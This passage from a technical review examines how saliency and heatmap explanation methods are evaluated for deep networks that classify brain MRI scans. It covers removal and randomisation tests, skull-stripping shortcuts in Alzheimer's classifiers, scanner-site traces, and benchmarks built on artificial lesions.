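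They scored similarity by mutual information, which measures how much information one map gives about the other. Unlike correlation, this score also rises when a network identifies a state from reduced activity in a region. Correlation produced the same pattern of results.

| Method | Faithful | Agrees with other evidence | Passes randomisation checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift SHAP | Yes | No | Yes |
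| DeepLift, Integrated Gradients, LRP, Input × Gradient | Yes | No | No |
| Gradients, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | No | Yes | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | No | Yes | No |

No method did well on both faithfulness and agreement. These ratings are relative, because the statistical analysis compared the other methods with DeepLift. A "no" for agreement means that a method's maps had a lower similarity score, but they may still highlight the right region.

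The 2022 preprint, *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, also found that more faithful explanations matched the reference less well, but its only reference was the general linear model. The comparison with NeuroQuery strengthens the result because NeuroQuery draws on other people's scans.

### Why the two scores separate

Thomas and colleagues explain the split by redundancy, as in the example of the three shrinking regions in Alzheimer's. A network can identify a mental state from a few voxels, while the general linear model shows every voxel whose activity differs. When people looked at faces, most methods highlighted the fusiform face area, which is known to respond to faces. The general linear model also found activity in parts of the temporal and parietal lobes. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation highlighted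 these areas too, but most of the faithful methods did not.

The removal test may also have caused part of the split. Suppose a decoder calculates A − 4B from two voxels and gives the right answer when the result is positive. In one trial A is 3 and B is 0.5, so the result is 1.

| Voxel | Size of gradient | Input × Gradient | Total after setting the voxel to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −2 |
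| B | 4 | −2 | 3 |

Plain gradients rank voxel B first, but setting B to zero increases the decoder's confidence in the correct answer. Input × Gradient ranks voxel A first, and setting A to zero makes the decoder give a wrong answer. Both methods describe the decoder correctly, but only Input × Gradient scores well on the test, because it estimates the effect of setting a voxel to zero.

All five methods that passed as faithful take the voxel's own value into account in this way, and the other four don't. Krishna and colleagues found a similar divide on tabular data. The trade-off may therefore come partly from how the methods define importance. A removal test with another fill-in value could also give a different result.

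Smoothness may also affect how well a heatmap matches published activity maps. Those maps are smooth because researchers blur the scans and average them over people, so a heatmap of scattered voxels inside the right region resembles them less than a blurred one does. Thomas and colleagues blurred the heatmaps in the same way before averaging them, which should reduce the advantage of smoother heatmaps.

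Blurring explanation maps can also improve their scores in removal tests. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), the researchers smoothed one method's maps for small photographs, and its score on a removal test with retraining rose to about the level of the best methods.

### Which method to use

For understanding how a network decides, Thomas and colleagues recommend DeepLift SHAP, with DeepLift as an alternative that needs less computation and Integrated Gradients where DeepLift is hard to implement. For using a network to study the brain, they recommend guided backpropagation if the network is built mainly on ReLUs and plain gradients otherwise.

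The second recommendation is harder to defend. A researcher who chooses a method because its maps resemble those of the general linear model could just run the general linear model. A deep network would be worth the trouble if it found something the standard analysis misses, such as voxels that are informative only in combination. But the recommended methods did worse at identifying what the network relied on.

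Thomas and colleagues advise checking any heatmap against standard analyses. They also think simpler decoders would be enough for many studies that distinguish a few mental states in tens to a hundred people.

### Scrambling the weights or the labels

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two checks, with the same controls as those suggested for Alzheimer's heatmaps. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and the second trains another network on shuffled labels. Both compare the new maps with the originals.

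On photographs, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed the first check because their maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without a trained network. With random weights, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient still showed the outline of a bird, because multiplying a picture by random numbers leaves much of the picture visible. However, the signs of their attributions no longer matched the originals.

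In the brain benchmark, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM passed both checks. Thomas and colleagues used different data, networks and similarity measures, and any of these could explain the reversal. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the task matters. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed a modified check.

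Passing a randomization check shows only that the map changes in some way when the weights or labels do. A program that filled every map with new random numbers would also pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that random noise scores very well on a similarity measure common in these checks, so checks that use it favour methods with speckled maps.

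Failing the test doesn't prove an explanation is unfaithful either. If only the upper layers are randomized, the lower layers still filter out the same parts of the image, so faithful maps should leave those parts blank both before and after. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, so randomizing that layer may barely affect the output.

Binder and colleagues also ran a removal test on photographs, in which guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients. So guided backpropagation failed the randomisation check on photographs but did well on removal, whereas in the brain benchmark it passed the randomisation check and did poorly on removal. Researchers can't assume that a result from either test will hold for their own network and data.

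### Retain and retrain

Rahman, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting models interpreting brain dynamics*, asked whether the highlighted data would be enough for another classifier to tell patients from healthy people. They trained neural networks on this task using functional MRI scans recorded at rest. The datasets covered autism (569 people), schizophrenia (311) and Alzheimer's disease (372). Each recording consisted of one time course for each of 53 networks of brain regions.

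The researchers explained the predictions with Integrated Gradients, with and without SmoothGrad's averaging. They kept the 5 per cent of each recording with the highest attributions and set the rest to zero. They then trained a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier, on the correlations between the resulting 53 time courses. For all three disorders, this classifier distinguished patients from healthy people better than one trained on a random 5 per cent of the data.

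The result suggests that the highlighted data contain information about the disorder. Like results from other tests that train a new model, it is weaker evidence that the original network used that information.

The random selection was also a weak baseline. A correlation between two time courses can use only the moments at which both have data. If the software keeps a random 5 per cent of each, both have data at only 0.25 per cent of moments (0.05²). Highlights that cluster in time would overlap more often. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that larger random samples did better because they allowed better estimates of the correlations. A fairer comparison would apply each person's pattern of highlights to another person's recording.

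A model might infer the diagnosis from the zeros themselves, as it can infer fraud from blanks in a payment table. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network only on the shapes of the areas that a removal test would delete from small photographs. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for complete photographs.

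In people with schizophrenia or Alzheimer's, the highlights were concentrated in short intervals, while in healthy people they were more spread out. The support vector machine could have learned this difference even if the retained values meant nothing. In autism, the timing did not differ between the groups, yet the highlighted data still did better than random data, so timing can't explain every result. Replacing all the retained values with 1 and training again would show how well the support vector machine does with only the positions of the highlights.

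### Fill-in value, class and patch size

Thomas and colleagues did not retrain their networks after setting voxels to zero, and accuracy sometimes fell below chance. They suggest that the altered scans consistently looked like the wrong mental state.

As with impossible payments, an input's unfamiliarity can itself change the output, sometimes greatly. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in photographs with a constant value. A trained network's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the useful information was still there, but the original network could not use it because the images were so unlike its training data.

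Rong and colleagues fill each gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the gap harder to spot. They ranked eight explanation methods by deleting the most important pixels first, and again by deleting the least important first. The two rankings were unrelated with a constant fill-in value (correlation −0.01), but the correlation was 0.61 with the blended values. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this method works only for images, so it can't help with payment tables.

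In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared values for filling in removed patches of breast MRI scans. Their network, a vision transformer, classified scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and was right for 57 per cent of 116 test cases. They removed patches in order of importance and calculated the area under the network's confidence curve. A smaller area means confidence fell faster.

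| Order of removal | Black | Image minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

(Attention masking makes the transformer skip a patch, so nothing has to replace it. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.)

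With black patches, the best method beats random removal by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods lead by 0.176. The black patches seem to disturb the network so much that the order of removal hardly matters.

Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout lead in every column, and their confidence intervals overlap. The fill-in value mainly affects how well the test separates good methods from poor ones, although Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the rankings depend strongly on it.

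The choice of class had a clearer effect on the ranking. Grad-CAM explains the score for one class, while a plain attention map is the same for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its area rose from 0.336 to 0.475. Grad-CAM went from tied for best to worse than a map of the last layer's attention, which had an area of 0.407. The averaging also changed how Grad-CAM treats negative gradients, so the loss of class information may not fully explain the worse result.

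In the brain benchmark, Thomas and colleagues always explained the score for the true mental state. The networks misclassified 22 per cent of the working-memory trials, so the heatmaps for those trials show evidence for an answer the network did not give.

Poolpol and colleagues also list patch size among the choices that can affect the result, but they did not vary it. Deleting a single voxel leaves much of its information in its neighbours, while deleting a block removes the neighbours too, including any that the explanation ranked low. Larger blocks should therefore favour coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's, because detail finer than a block does not affect the result. Thomas and colleagues deleted individual voxels, while Binder and colleagues replaced whole patches with blurred ones. This difference may be one reason guided backpropagation did badly in one test and well in the other.

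## Skull removal and misleading cues in Alzheimer's classifiers

Before training an Alzheimer's classifier, researchers usually run software that deletes the scalp, skull and neck from each scan. This step, called skull-stripping, prevents the network from picking up irrelevant features from the rest of the head. It also leaves the brain on a black background, with a sharp outline that the original scan did not have. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) investigated how that outline changes what a network learns, mainly by altering the scans and training new networks.

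### Eight versions of the same scans

The researchers took 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 healthy people from ADNI, and matched the two groups for age and sex. Software aligned every scan to a standard brain. The researchers made one version of the scans with the whole head and another with only the brain, then made three binarised versions of each, in which every voxel is either black or white. For each of the eight versions, they trained the same small network up to 30 times, with ten random splits of the data and three random sets of starting weights.

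To binarise a scan, software turns every voxel above a brightness threshold white and the rest black. The thresholds were 13.75, 27.5 and 41.25 per cent of the typical brightness of white matter. Suppose white matter has a brightness of 100, grey matter 65 and fluid 20. In a skull-stripped scan, the lowest threshold turns all three white, so only the brain's outline remains. The two higher thresholds turn the fluid black, so the ventricles appear as holes. None of the three thresholds separates grey from white matter, so a network trained on these scans can use only shapes and volumes. If it does as well as a network trained on ordinary greyscale scans, the task doesn't require tissue texture.

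| Scans | Accuracy on ADNI | Accuracy on Austrian scans |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head, greyscale | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Whole head, 13.75% threshold | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Whole head, 27.5% threshold | 72.7% | 51.9% |
| Whole head, 41.25% threshold | 78.0% | 69.5% |
| Stripped, greyscale | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Stripped, 13.75% threshold | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| Stripped, 27.5% threshold | 79.6% | 52.2% |
| Stripped, 41.25% threshold | 81.6% | about 68% |

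On ADNI, skull stripping raised accuracy on greyscale scans by more than ten points. After stripping, removing texture had little effect on accuracy, which fell by 3.5 points when little more than the outline remained and not at all at the highest threshold. Accuracy was stable only across the stripped versions, although the study's summary describes it as stable across preprocessing conditions. Across all eight conditions, it varied by 19 points.

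The researchers compared each version with the stripped greyscale scans using McNemar's test, which uses only the scans that one network classified correctly and the other did not. They tested accuracy, sensitivity (the share of patients identified) and specificity (the share of healthy people identified) separately for each training run. After they corrected for multiple testing, 120 of 600 comparisons were significant. Only 13 of these involved the stripped black-and-white scans.

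These tests are weak evidence that the stripped versions are equivalent. Each test set had only about 300 scans, and the smallest difference in accuracy that reached significance was about ten points, so a real loss of three points would nearly always have gone undetected. The averages over many runs are more informative and also suggest that the loss was small.

### Heatmaps at the edge of the brain

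The black-and-white networks show what information is enough for the task, but not what the greyscale network relied on, because a network that can manage without texture might still use it when it is available. Tinauer and colleagues therefore compared the black-and-white networks' LRP heatmaps with the greyscale network's.

In the heatmaps for skull-stripped greyscale scans, most of the relevance lay along the boundary of the brain tissue. Heatmaps for skull-stripped black-and-white scans correlated with these at 0.51 to 0.58, while those for whole-head scans correlated at only 0.08 to 0.23. The researchers also measured how far the areas holding the top 40 per cent of the relevance overlapped, dividing the number of voxels highlighted in both maps by the number highlighted in either. The overlap was 0.24 to 0.31 for the stripped black-and-white scans and at most 0.10 for the whole-head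 scans.

Part of this contrast was inevitable because LRP gives no relevance to voxels with a value of zero, so heatmaps of stripped scans are blank outside the brain whatever the networks learned. The similarity measures also disagreed. Whole-head scans at the lowest threshold scored 0.87 on a measure that compares local patterns, better than two of the three stripped versions, but their correlation with the reference was only 0.08.

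The comparison also lacks a baseline correlation between two greyscale runs. Eitel and Ritter found that heatmaps differ between training runs of the same network on the same scans. If two greyscale runs correlated at 0.6, then 0.58 would mean that removing the texture had changed almost nothing, whereas if they correlated at 0.9, it would mean that the networks with and without texture had learned noticeably different things.

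Someone who saw only the greyscale heatmap would have had little reason to suspect that the network was using the brain's outline. In Alzheimer's the cortex thins and the ventricles grow, so relevance in either place looks like a response to atrophy and would do well on an atlas-based score. It could equally be a response to traces left by the skull-removal software. This possibility is worth taking seriously because networks shown little except the outline did nearly as well.

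An earlier study from the same group, *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (2022), shows how much heatmaps can change with the preparation of the scans and the training of the network. The most relevant areas were in the scalp and skull in scans without skull stripping, and on the surface of the brain in scans with it. The researchers also trained networks with a method that steers relevance into the brain, and those heatmaps highlighted only deep tissue next to the ventricles. These maps look the most medically plausible, but relevance inside the brain is poor evidence that the networks had found the disease, because the training encouraged it.

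### Is the outline a shortcut?

Tinauer and colleagues call their finding shortcut learning and compare it to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people. Brain volume is closely related to Alzheimer's, so it is not a shortcut in the strict sense of a cue that has nothing to do with the disease. In *Improving the SIENA performance using BEaST brain extraction*, Nakamura, Eskildsen and colleagues (2018) found from ADNI scans that patients lost about 1.8 per cent of their brain volume over a year and healthy people lost 0.6 per cent. At those rates, patients would lose nearly 9 per cent over five years and healthy people 3 per cent.

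A network that relies on the brain's outline may therefore be measuring real shrinkage, since aligning the scans to a standard brain removes only some of the difference in size. Tinauer and colleagues describe volume as a well-established feature, and they partly object that the networks neglected subtler changes within the tissue. That is a fair criticism of a network meant to discover new signs of disease, but it doesn't make volume a spurious sign.

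The outline would be a shortcut if the software made different mistakes in patients than in healthy people. For example, if it tended to leave a strip of membrane attached where the brain has shrunk away from the skull, the network could recognise patients by the strip. Earlier work cited by Nakamura and colleagues gives some reason to worry, because a widely used stripping program wrongly included 3.8 per cent of voxels on ADNI scans and 1.3 per cent on scans of healthy young people. But ADNI contains healthy older people as well as patients, so these figures don't show that the errors are related to diagnosis.

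*Positron emission tomography and magnetic resonance imaging methods and datasets* (2023) describes similar evidence from quality checks in a different program, a study of inherited Alzheimer's. Software that divides the brain into regions failed more often when people had more severe disease or moved during the scan, and the researchers expected both problems to be more common in people with symptoms.

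The results on Austrian scans are consistent with a shortcut but don't prove that the networks used one. When Tinauer and colleagues ran the ADNI-trained networks on 759 scans from two studies at their own university, the advantage of skull-stripping greyscale scans fell from 10.5 points to 0.6. A likely reason, given in the supplement to *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, is that brain volumes after stripping differed systematically from those in ADNI despite identical processing, while the whole-head scans showed no such shift.

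Networks that measured real atrophy would fail in the same way if their scores shifted but the cut-off stayed the same. If the shift were the same for everyone, the networks would still rank patients above healthy people, and a new cut-off would restore the accuracy. The area under the curve could reveal whether the ranking survived, but the printed values seem to come from yes-or-no decisions, as in the study by Psychoula and colleagues. Stripping also can't explain all of the failures, since accuracy with whole-head scans fell to near chance at the 27.5 per cent threshold.

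*A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* (2025) interprets a gain from skull stripping much more favourably. Stripping raised an MRI classifier's accuracy from 78.2 to 82.0 per cent, and the researchers concluded that it had removed noise and made the model focus on the brain. The rise in accuracy is consistent with both this explanation and the one about outlines.

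One test would be to correct the outlines by hand and retrain the networks. If accuracy fell, the networks had probably been relying on the software's errors. If it stayed the same, the useful information was probably the shape of the brain itself. Another option is to leave a margin of a few millimetres around every brain, so that the artificial edge no longer follows the cortex.

### Networks that recognise the hospital

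Scanners also leave traces in the images they produce. In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell which of 41 sites had produced a scan, using 1,880 skull-stripped scans collected for research on Parkinson's disease. The networks were right 85 per cent of the time, and matching the brightness of the scans to a common reference made no difference.

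The researchers then replaced each scan with a map of how much each part of the brain had to stretch or shrink to fit a standard brain. These maps contain no brightness information, yet a network still identified the site for 54 per cent of people. Its SmoothGrad heatmaps highlighted the ventricles and the grooves of the cortex. If the network had been trained to detect dementia, most readers would have taken this for atrophy. Atrophy might in fact explain part of the result, because the sites had recruited people of different ages and with different shares of patients. But errors in fitting scans to the standard brain are also common in these areas, and Souza and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart.

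More recent work suggests that the traces are very hard to avoid. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) tested large networks that other researchers had trained on tens of thousands of scans for general reuse. A simple classifier used a network's output to predict which of six sites a scan came from, and scored about 0.95 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored just as well using the output of an untrained network, or using the scan itself shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, each more than a centimetre wide. Adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis barely changed the result. These scans still included the skull, unlike those of Souza and colleagues.

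Recognising the site helps a disease classifier only if the share of patients differs between sites. It did in the ADNI scans from which Tinauer and colleagues drew their sample. One site had contributed 40 scans of patients and none of healthy people, and another 76 of healthy people and none of patients. The researchers matched the groups for age and sex but not site, so some of the accuracy on ADNI could come from recognising scanners. Scanner recognition probably doesn't explain the benefit of skull stripping, though, because the whole-head greyscale scans should contain at least as much information about the scanner as the stripped ones, and networks trained on them did no worse in Austria.

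### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Tinauer and colleagues suspected skull-stripping before they started. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can expose a shortcut that nobody suspects. In one task, a network estimated children's stage of development from hand X-rays. The researchers stamped a hospital tag on every training X-ray from one age group. They accepted a model as flawed only if adding the tag to other X-rays switched more than 85 per cent of its predictions to that group, and as sound only if it switched less than 10 per cent.

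They compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Heatmaps compared | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model on tagged X-rays, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model on tagged X-rays, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
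| Flawed and sound models on untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the flawed model used it. They also highlighted it, only somewhat less, when the sound model didn't use it, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily reject a sound model.

The last row represents an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag and looks at X-rays without it. Adebayo and colleagues treat high similarity between the two models' heatmaps as a sign that the heatmaps give no warning. By that standard only guided backpropagation clearly fails, because the other methods produced rather different maps. But the engineer has no sound model to compare with, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations of flawed and sound models, and argues that some explanations may detect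 unknown shortcuts. That would help mainly if the engineer could find a sound model, or a program that recognises flawed ones.

The methods did worse when the shortcut was a slight background blur instead of a tag. Errors in the brain's outline and traces left by the scanner are more like the blur, since nobody would notice them by looking at the scan.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw no explanations gave the flawed model a median of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave it 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. The heatmaps may have raised some doubts, but they did not lead people to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV,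 which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names.

Researchers can also test brain-scan classifiers for a specific suspected shortcut. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) check whether an Alzheimer's classifier relies on signs of a patient's sex. They train two more networks, one to predict sex and a "balanced" one to detect Alzheimer's from data in which the disease is about equally common in both sexes. For each network, they rank brain regions by average attribution. If the classifier's ranking is closer to the sex network's than the balanced network's ranking is, the classifier may be using sex as a shortcut. The method works even when nobody can see the signs of sex in a scan. Skull-stripping doesn't remove the problem, as the team's earlier study, *Invisible Attributes,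 Visible Biases* (2025), showed with stripped scans. But the method can only test attributes that someone has thought of and recorded. Similar rankings also don't prove that the classifier uses sex, since sex and Alzheimer's may affect some of the same regions.

Tinauer and colleagues used software to cluster the heatmaps of individual scans and looked for unusual groups, which does not require suspecting a particular misleading cue in advance. For whole-head scans at the highest threshold, one group unexpectedly highlighted parts of the skull. The researchers noticed it because the skull is obviously not brain tissue, but they would not have noticed a group that highlighted the ventricles for the wrong reason. New networks trained on skull-stripped scans at the same threshold reached 81.6 per cent, compared with 78.0 for whole-head scans, so the networks did not need information from the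 skull to perform as well.

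## Artificial lesions added to healthy brain scans

Researchers can get closer to a known answer by adding artificial signs of disease to scans. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, added two kinds of artificial lesions to scans of healthy brains and trained networks to tell the two kinds apart. Because their software placed every lesion, it could also record which pixels belonged to a lesion.

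The scans came from 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37 in the Human Connectome Project, a large American collection. The researchers cut the scans into about 41,600 slices of 270 by 270 pixels.

### Making a lesion

The software starts with random noise, blurs it and turns every pixel black or white, which leaves white blobs of many shapes. It trims the blobs and measures how round each one is:

Compactness = 4π × area ÷ perimeter²

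A circle scores 1, a square 0.79, and a strip six times as long as it is wide 0.38. Blobs scoring above 0.8 become regular lesions, those below 0.4 become irregular ones, and the software discards the rest. The software then softens the outlines slightly and puts three to five lesions of the same kind at random places in the brain.

The lesions loosely resemble white matter hyperintensities, patches of altered tissue that are common in ageing brains and in some dementias. Oliveira and colleagues admit that dividing the lesions into round and elongated ones has no medical basis. They would have preferred to compare healthy brains with brains that have lesions, but defining which pixels a heatmap should highlight in a healthy brain is hard.

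Gjølbye and colleagues, who reused the benchmark in 2025, give a formula for blending a lesion into a slice:

New brightness = (1 − L) × tissue brightness + 0.5 × L

L is 1 inside a lesion, 0 outside it, and between 0 and 1 along its softened border. If the tissue has a brightness of 0.3, the middle of the lesion gets a brightness of 0.5, and a border pixel with L = 0.5 gets a brightness of 0.4.

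The pixels where L is above zero form the mask, which serves as the ground truth. Oliveira and colleagues score a heatmap by its precision. If the mask has 300 pixels, they take the 300 pixels with the largest absolute attributions and calculate what share of them lies in the mask. A random map would score about 0.004, because 300 pixels are 0.4 per cent of the slice.

(The printed definition of the mask includes every pixel where L "≠ 1 or" L "≠ 0". Every number meets that condition, so the whole slice would count as lesion and every heatmap would score 1. The researchers evidently meant the non-zero pixels.)

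Placing the lesions at random makes them less realistic, but it makes the test fairer because a heatmap that highlights the same area in everyone gets almost no advantage from doing so, unlike in the multiple sclerosis study by Eitel and colleagues.

### Photographs or brain scans first

Medical datasets are often small, so researchers often train a network on another task before retraining it on the one they care about. Oliveira and colleagues studied how this pre-training affects the explanations. They used two copies of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network. One had learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, and the other had learned to tell men's brains from women's on slices without lesions. They then retrained the copies on the lesion task to five degrees, from just the first block of layers to the whole network.

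All the networks except those with the least retraining passed 90 per cent accuracy. The networks pre-trained on photographs were more accurate, but among networks of similar accuracy, those pre-trained on brain scans had better heatmaps with every explanation method. The gap was large for Deconvolution, an older method related to guided backpropagation. With photograph pre-training, its heatmaps often showed a regular grid roughly in the shape of the brain.

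Oliveira and colleagues suspect that a network pre-trained on photographs still contains detectors for objects such as cats and dogs, and that these detectors disturb the heatmaps. But the network may also respond to irrelevant structures in the brain, in which case a faithful heatmap would score badly too. The pre-training sets also differ in size and number of classes, as well as in the type of picture. ImageNet pre-training uses over a million photographs in a thousand classes, while the brain-scan network learned from 24,924 slices in two classes.

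The most important finding for a doctor is that a correct prediction did not guarantee a correct heatmap. Across the 2,371 slices that all the networks classified correctly, heatmap scores for single images ranged from very good to very poor within the same method.

They included an untrained network and two edge filters, Sobel and Laplace, as controls. They plotted the controls beside the explanation methods but did not discuss which performed better.

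### Edge filters against explanation methods

Gjølbye and colleagues published results for that comparison, using slices shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels and a small network with over 90 per cent accuracy. They used two measures. The first is how far the attributions would have to move to be spread evenly over the lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image. The second is the share of the attribution that lies outside the lesions. Lower is better for both. The last two columns count only pixels or patches with an importance above 0.9 on a scale up to 1.

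| Method | Distance | Share outside | Distance, top only | Share outside, top only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89.4% | 0.166 | 53.8% |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 89.8% | 0.158 | 55.4% |
| DeepLift | 0.103 | 89.7% | 0.171 | 56.9% |
| Plain gradients | 0.124 | 93.3% | 0.171 | 80.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.124 | 93.3% | 0.167 | 80.3% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 95.6% | 0.185 | 100% |
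| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 95.0% | 0.276 | 100% |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 96.9% | 0.102 | 82.7% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97.1% | 0.196 | 97.6% |

(Gradient SHAP estimates Shapley values by averaging gradients between a baseline and the input.)

When all the attribution is counted, plain gradients and guided backpropagation do only slightly better than an edge filter. PatternLocal, which corrects LIME's output for suppressor variables, does worse than both filters, partly because LIME and PatternLocal explained whole patches of the slice instead of single pixels. If a lesion fills a fifth of its patch, even an explanation that highlights only that patch puts 80 per cent of the attribution outside the lesion.

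Gjølbye and colleagues consider the top-only columns more realistic because people usually look at the most important regions. PatternLocal has the shortest distance there, but the cut-off treats patches and pixels differently. If only a single pixel remained after the cut-off, in the exact centre of one lesion, none of the attribution would lie outside the lesions, yet the distance would be large because the measure spreads that pixel's attribution over all the other lesions too. PatternLocal's distance of 0.102 is also no better than the 0.101 Integrated Gradients achieved without a cut-off.

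With the cut-off, Integrated Gradients placed just over half of its attribution outside the lesions, and the standard deviation was 43 percentage points. Its strongest highlights therefore tended to be either on a lesion or far from one.

### A network that needs only one lesion

All the lesions in a slice have the same kind of shape, so a network can classify the slice from any one of them. If a slice has five lesions of 60 pixels each and the network relies on only one, a faithful heatmap ranks that lesion's 60 pixels first. If the other 240 of its top 300 pixels fall outside the mask, its precision is 60/300, or 0.2. An unfaithful heatmap that marks all five lesions has a precision of 1.

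The network may not need the whole of that lesion either. Its outline distinguishes a round lesion from an elongated one, and in a round lesion with a radius of 5 pixels, the outermost one-pixel ring makes up only 36 per cent of the area. The tissue just beyond the border is also informative because it shows where the lesion stops, but highlighting it counts as an error because it lies outside the mask.

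A high score can also mislead, because both classes contain lesions and finding them doesn't reveal the class. A program that marked every bright blob would score well, but its output wouldn't show how the network distinguishes round lesions from elongated ones.

There is a good argument for using the mask. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which uses geometric shapes on busy drawings from *Where's Waldo?*, gives every class the same range of backgrounds. The background then can't predict the class, so the researchers count any attribution to it as an error. The lesion benchmark also distributes its lesions at random. This removes the background as a clue, but it doesn't show that the network uses every pixel of every lesion or ignores background pixels that help it cancel noise.

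*XAI-Units* (2025) pairs artificial data with hand-built models instead of trained ones, because a trained network may not follow the rule that produced the data. Researchers therefore know the model's true reasons, but a hand-built model may have little in common with the networks that hospitals use.

The lesion benchmark also allows a removal test that neither lesion study reports trying. When part of a real scan is removed, it is hard to know what to put in its place, but here the researchers have the original slice. They could replace one lesion with the exact healthy tissue and see whether the output changes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe earlier work that did this with computer-generated birds, removing a wing or a beak and recording the effect on the network. Because the lesions can substitute for one another, researchers would have to remove them in combinations as well as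 one at a time.

### Heatmaps drawn to bright patches

An inserted lesion may attract attribution because it stands out, regardless of what the network has learned. Some of the researchers who built the benchmark raise this objection in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, varying how often a translucent watermark appeared. The watermark was on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats in one condition, on half of each in another, and on none in a third.

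The first group of networks clearly relied on the watermark, because their area under the curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test pictures where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The heatmaps hardly reflected this reliance. On watermarked test pictures, the methods gave the watermark's area about twice the average attribution in all three conditions, even for networks that had never seen a watermark. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio, while whether training had made the watermark informative or merely common explained only 2 or 3 per cent.

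Brightness strongly affected the attributions. When the researchers recoded the pictures so that dark pixels had high values, Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark. They warn that conspicuous artificial lesions could inflate scores in the same way, and call for inserted features that blend in better.

This could explain part of the ranking on the lesion images. Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and DeepLift lead when everything is counted, and all three depend on how far a pixel's value lies from a baseline. Oliveira and colleagues used a black image as the baseline, which favours bright pixels. Real white matter hyperintensities are bright on other types of MRI, but on the T1-weighted scans used here they usually look darker than the surrounding tissue or don't show at all. A method could therefore do well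 on the benchmark but miss real hyperintensities.

Sharp edges seem to be less of a problem. The strongest responses of both edge filters fell entirely outside the lesions, which Gjølbye and colleagues describe as diffuse.

The network trained to tell men's brains from women's had not been trained on any scans with lesions, so it would make a good control, like the sex-classification network in the study by Leonardsen and colleagues. Inverting the grey scale and retraining would test the effect of brightness. Researchers can also leave the scans unaltered and change what the network is trained to predict.

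### A leaderboard for explanation methods

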